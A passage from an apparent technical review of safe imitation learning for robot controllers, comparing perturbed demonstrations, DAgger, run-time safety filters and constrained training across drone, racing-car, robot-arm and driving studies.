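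The evidence from the comparison with the filter is much weaker. In the layout with two obstacles in each row, the filtered copy crashed in two of its five flights and SAFE-GIL's copy in none of its five. If the two copies were equally safe and two of the ten flights ended in a crash, there would be a 22% chance that both crashes were the filtered copy's.

### Using perturbation together with filters and DAgger

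Adding the exact-state filter to the controller trained with SAFE-GIL reduced the taxiing aircraft's remaining excursions and hardly affected how well it followed the centreline. This controller could steer back by itself, so the filter needed to correct it less.

Qiu and colleagues tested a similar combination on their simulated racing car. Their filter handed control to an MPC controller whenever a 50-step prediction ended in a collision. The filter made both the cloned copy and the MPC-SafeGIL copy safer, but the MPC-SafeGIL copy without the filter still collided less often than the cloned copy with it. The filter often could not prevent a collision when the cloned copy had already steered the car towards the kerb at high speed.

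This result does not show that perturbation is safer than a filter with a correct safe set. If each step lasted 0.01 seconds, as in the disturbance calculation for the same car, the filter looked only half a second ahead. At its top speed of 20 metres per second, the car needs two seconds to stop when braking at 10 metres per second squared, so the filter could intervene too late.

Perturbation also combines well with DAgger. Ciftci and colleagues ran DAgger on the simulated wheeled robot and disturbed the expert while it was in control. The resulting controllers were safer than those from DAgger alone and performed the task better than those from SAFE-GIL alone.

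The scalar example shows why perturbing trajectories and DAgger can complement each other. A copy trained on tilts up to 0.1 matches the expert there, so it never leaves that range if every run starts inside it. DAgger therefore collects no states outside the range, however many rounds it runs, and the pole still falls after the gust. Pushing the pole while recording the expert supplies the missing states. DAgger can still find mistakes that nobody thought to provoke with a disturbance.

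DAgger needs good labels in the states the copy reaches. In the racing test, the expert was a simple program that steered towards the nearest of a series of points along the track. Its commands were reasonable near its usual path but erratic and too aggressive in many of the states the copy reached, so DAgger's copies did worse than those trained by plain behaviour cloning.

### Tests by other researchers

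The comparisons with filters come from two papers that share two authors, Ciftci and Bansal, and the results in both favour the group's own methods. Independent studies have tested other kinds of perturbation, mostly measuring task success, with mixed results.

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026), a study of robot arms in narrow, cluttered spaces, shows the clearest gain. It builds on HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert decides when to take over from the copy. The method shifts states in the recorded interventions and generates smooth movements back to the expert's path. As in DART, the size of the shifts depends on the copy's errors, but this method estimates those errors from existing recordings and simulation, so the expert never has to work under disturbance.

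The table gives success rates for a simulated arm with three links. The expert was a planning program.

| Training | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 79.9% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| HG-DAgger with fitted perturbations | 82.0% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| HG-DAgger with the largest fixed perturbations | 83.2% | 85.1% | 84.8% |

Behaviour cloning without interventions succeeded in 68.0% of runs, so most of the improvement came from the expert's interventions. The fitted perturbations added an average of 2.8 percentage points over the five rounds. They also saved expert time, since two rounds with them gave a higher success rate than four rounds without. Large fixed perturbations helped at first but hurt in the last two rounds. Wang and Kantor found that the best perturbation size shrank as the learned controller improved, which suggests that engineers should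 adjust the size during training instead of choosing it once.

In a photorealistic simulation, a learned controller that used camera images succeeded 68.8% of the time after one round with perturbations and 57.4% without. The standard errors were 4.2 and 5.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The perturbed examples changed the recorded joint positions but kept the original images, so they did not include what the camera would show from the new positions.

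Perturbing trajectories brought no gain in one study of self-driving. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) investigated why driving models that score well on recorded data often fail to make a simple turn in simulation. They trained part of an open-source lane-keeping model, first on recorded drives and then with DAgger in the AlpaSim simulator. The model completed 19% of turns in the simulator before this training, 51% after training on the recordings and 76% after DAgger.

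They then added recovery data by pushing the car off its line at a turn and labelling the way back. When they pushed the model off course in 27 tests, it recovered in 23, compared with 14 for a control model that had trained equally long without the new data. But when the models drove by themselves, the recovery data did not improve turning in any of the three simulators. The model had learned to correct the deviations in its training data, but this did not help with the errors it made on its own.

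This finding depended on the control model, which was trained for equally long without any new data. Two versions with recovery data and altered navigation routes completed 8 and 9 percentage points more turns in one of the simulators than the model they started from, but most of that gain came from the additional training. Wang and Kantor avoided this problem by training all their controllers in each environment for the same number of steps from the same starting point.

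Gao and colleagues also measured which deviations cause failures. Turning the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise completed. Each model failed this way only when the car was turned towards one particular side, which differed between models. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 tests. Training with random disturbances could therefore produce a lot of data about deviations that rarely cause failures.

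On a simulated humanoid, Zhang and colleagues found that adding plain noise while recording demonstrations was more reliable than DAgger or DART, because DAgger collected data from poor early versions of the learned controller and DART could shape its noise too aggressively. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* tested whether noise could replace long action chunks. Noise raised success in some settings, but there was no clear evidence that it reduced the need for long chunks. The paper does not present this as a clean test, because the scripted expert's actions also depended on earlier events.

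None of these studies compares SAFE-GIL with constrained training. Cao and Borrelli's racing study tests several forms of constrained training and a filtered expert under the same conditions, but it does not test any form of perturbation.

### What each approach requires

An engineer who cannot meet an approach's requirements cannot use it, even if it works well in tests. In the table, "copy only" means the trained controller runs without further safety computation.

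| Approach | Known constraints? | Dynamics model? | Access to the expert | Simulator? | Run-time computation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise during recording, including DART | No | No | Performs the task under disturbance | Optional | Copy only | Limits the distance from the expert's path, for smooth systems |
| SAFE-GIL | Yes | Yes | Performs the task under disturbance | Optional | Copy only | None |
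| MPC-SafeGIL | Yes | A simulator is enough | Performs the task under disturbance | Yes | Copy only | None |
| Perturbing recorded data | For tube MPC | Known or learned | Recordings are enough | Optional | Copy only | None for the copy |
| DAgger | No | No | Labels the copy's states | Advisable | Copy only | Limits the extra cost if the expert can recover from mistakes |
| Repairing a trained controller | Yes | Yes | None | Usually | Copy only | Usually none beyond the tested runs |
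| Run-time filter | Yes | Yes | None | Optional | Filter and state estimate | Hard constraint if the model, state and safe set are correct |
| Constrained training | Yes | Usually | Recordings or live labels | Often | Copy, plus any safety layer | Training states only, unless a safety layer remains |
| Safety proof | Yes | Yes, except for tests by sampling | Sometimes a specially designed expert | For sampling | Copy only | A whole region, or a probability |
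| Learning constraints | No | Depends on the method | Recordings | Often | Copy or filter | Usually none |
| Safe reinforcement learning | As a cost for each violation | No | None | Yes | Copy only | Limits average violations |

Perturbing trajectories is one of the few approaches that use knowledge of danger during training and need only the learned controller at run time. But it cannot guarantee that the controller will stay in a safe set. A run-time filter can guarantee this, but only under conditions that the camera estimates and the quadrotor's delay both violated.

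### Why violation rates do not give a ranking

SAFE-GIL's wheeled robot collided in 7% of runs in its best result, while the racing car trained with Cao and Borrelli's alternating method violated its limits in 1% of episodes. The tests differ in almost every respect, so these figures do not show that alternating training is safer.

One difference is run length. The racing episodes lasted up to 800 steps, and a 0.1% risk of failure at each step compounds to a 55% risk over 800 steps.

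The choice of starting states in a test matters just as much. The copy of the pole's expert that learned only from tilts up to 0.1 recovers from any tilt below 0.35. It therefore never fails when a test draws starting tilts evenly from the range up to 0.3, but it fails in 53% of runs when the test draws them from the whole safe set.

Researchers also count different events. The racing study counts episodes in which the car broke its limits, Römer and colleagues count cases in which the arm could have hit someone too hard, and SafeVLA's cost adds up every violation in an episode.

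The driving study shows how much the choice of simulator can change the result. One model completed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Gao and colleagues observed that most models did best in the simulator their developers had used.

Comparing methods by their improvement over behaviour cloning is still unfair, because that improvement depends on the amount of data. SAFE-GIL, for example, had its largest advantage with few demonstrations. A fair comparison needs the same robot, data, starting states, definition of failure and amount of training, and similar effort tuning each method.

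### A known system with few state variables

For a small wheeled robot with three state variables, an accurate model and reliable position measurements, engineers can compute the safe set in seconds and use it in a run-time filter. This is the safest choice because the filter can enforce a hard constraint at every state in the set. The model has to include any control delay, for instance by treating the last command as an extra state variable.

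Perturbed demonstrations still help the filtered robot finish its task. Suppose a gust tilts the pole to 0.72. The copy trained without disturbances can recover only from tilts below 0.35, so the filter must apply full correction for 15 steps before the copy can take over. The copy trained with a push of 0.1 can recover from any tilt below 0.7, so the filter can return control after three steps.

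If the robot's computer is too slow to run a safety filter, engineers can try to prove that the learned controller is safe without one. Such proofs are most practical for systems of this size.

### A robot that works from camera images

If the robot has only a camera when it runs, the taxiing test suggests that a filter with an estimated position may add little, even with 10,000 extra images to train the estimator. SAFE-GIL or MPC-SafeGIL is a better starting point if the engineers can write down the constraints and know the exact state during recording. A simulator or a laboratory tracking system provides that state.

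The drone experiments by Qiu and colleagues give some evidence that the benefit carries over from simulation to real flight, although their copy used eight distance sensors and velocity estimates, not a camera. The copy trained with disturbances avoided collisions in 73% of simulated runs and did about as well in real flights. The cloned copy avoided them in 41% of simulated runs and did worse than that in real flights. When a pedestrian walked across the drone's path in a separate test, the copy trained with disturbances avoided the person and completed the flight, while the cloned copy consistently failed.

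These failure rates are far too high for a robot that could injure someone. If the robot is safe when it stops, a separate distance sensor can trigger the brakes without an estimate from the camera. DAgger can add further corrections if the expert can label the states the copy reaches. The engineers should also test several disturbance bounds, since the aircraft became much safer only between 0.3 and 0.5.

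### Recorded data and nothing else

Engineers who have only a fixed set of recordings cannot disturb the expert, ask for labels or let the learned controller practise. Their options depend on what they know about the system.

If engineers know the dynamics, they can shift the recorded states and calculate the actions that lead back to the recorded path, as tube MPC does. For an arm whose actions are target joint positions, a smooth movement back to the path is enough, as in Wang and Kantor's experiments. If the robot will also have a reliable state estimate when it runs, engineers can add a safety filter, which does not depend on how the learned controller was trained.

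Engineers who do not know the dynamics can learn a model from the recorded demonstrations and use it to generate corrections. If the system is stable on its own, they can use action chunks instead. Neither option can reveal a hazard that is absent from the recordings.

A simulator would allow engineers to find out which recorded states matter most, even without the expert. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, train an adversary to add small errors to a finished copy's actions so that the task fails. They score each recorded state by how much the worst small error there increases the predicted risk of failure,

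$$C(x) = \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} Q(x, \bar u + \delta) - Q(x, \bar u),$$

where $\bar u$ is the expert's action, $\delta$ the error, $\epsilon$ its largest allowed size, and $Q$ a learned prediction that is higher when failure is more likely. When a robot picks up a hammer, for example, the score peaks just before the grasp, when a slight misalignment can make the hammer slip. Training then gives these states more weight. The researchers report higher task success than with ordinary behaviour cloning in both simulated and real manipulation.

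The method can only give more weight to states that are in the recordings. In the scalar example, the recorded tilts, up to 0.1, are all too far from the edge for a single motor error to lead to a fall. Giving some of them more weight would not teach the copy to recover from the gust.
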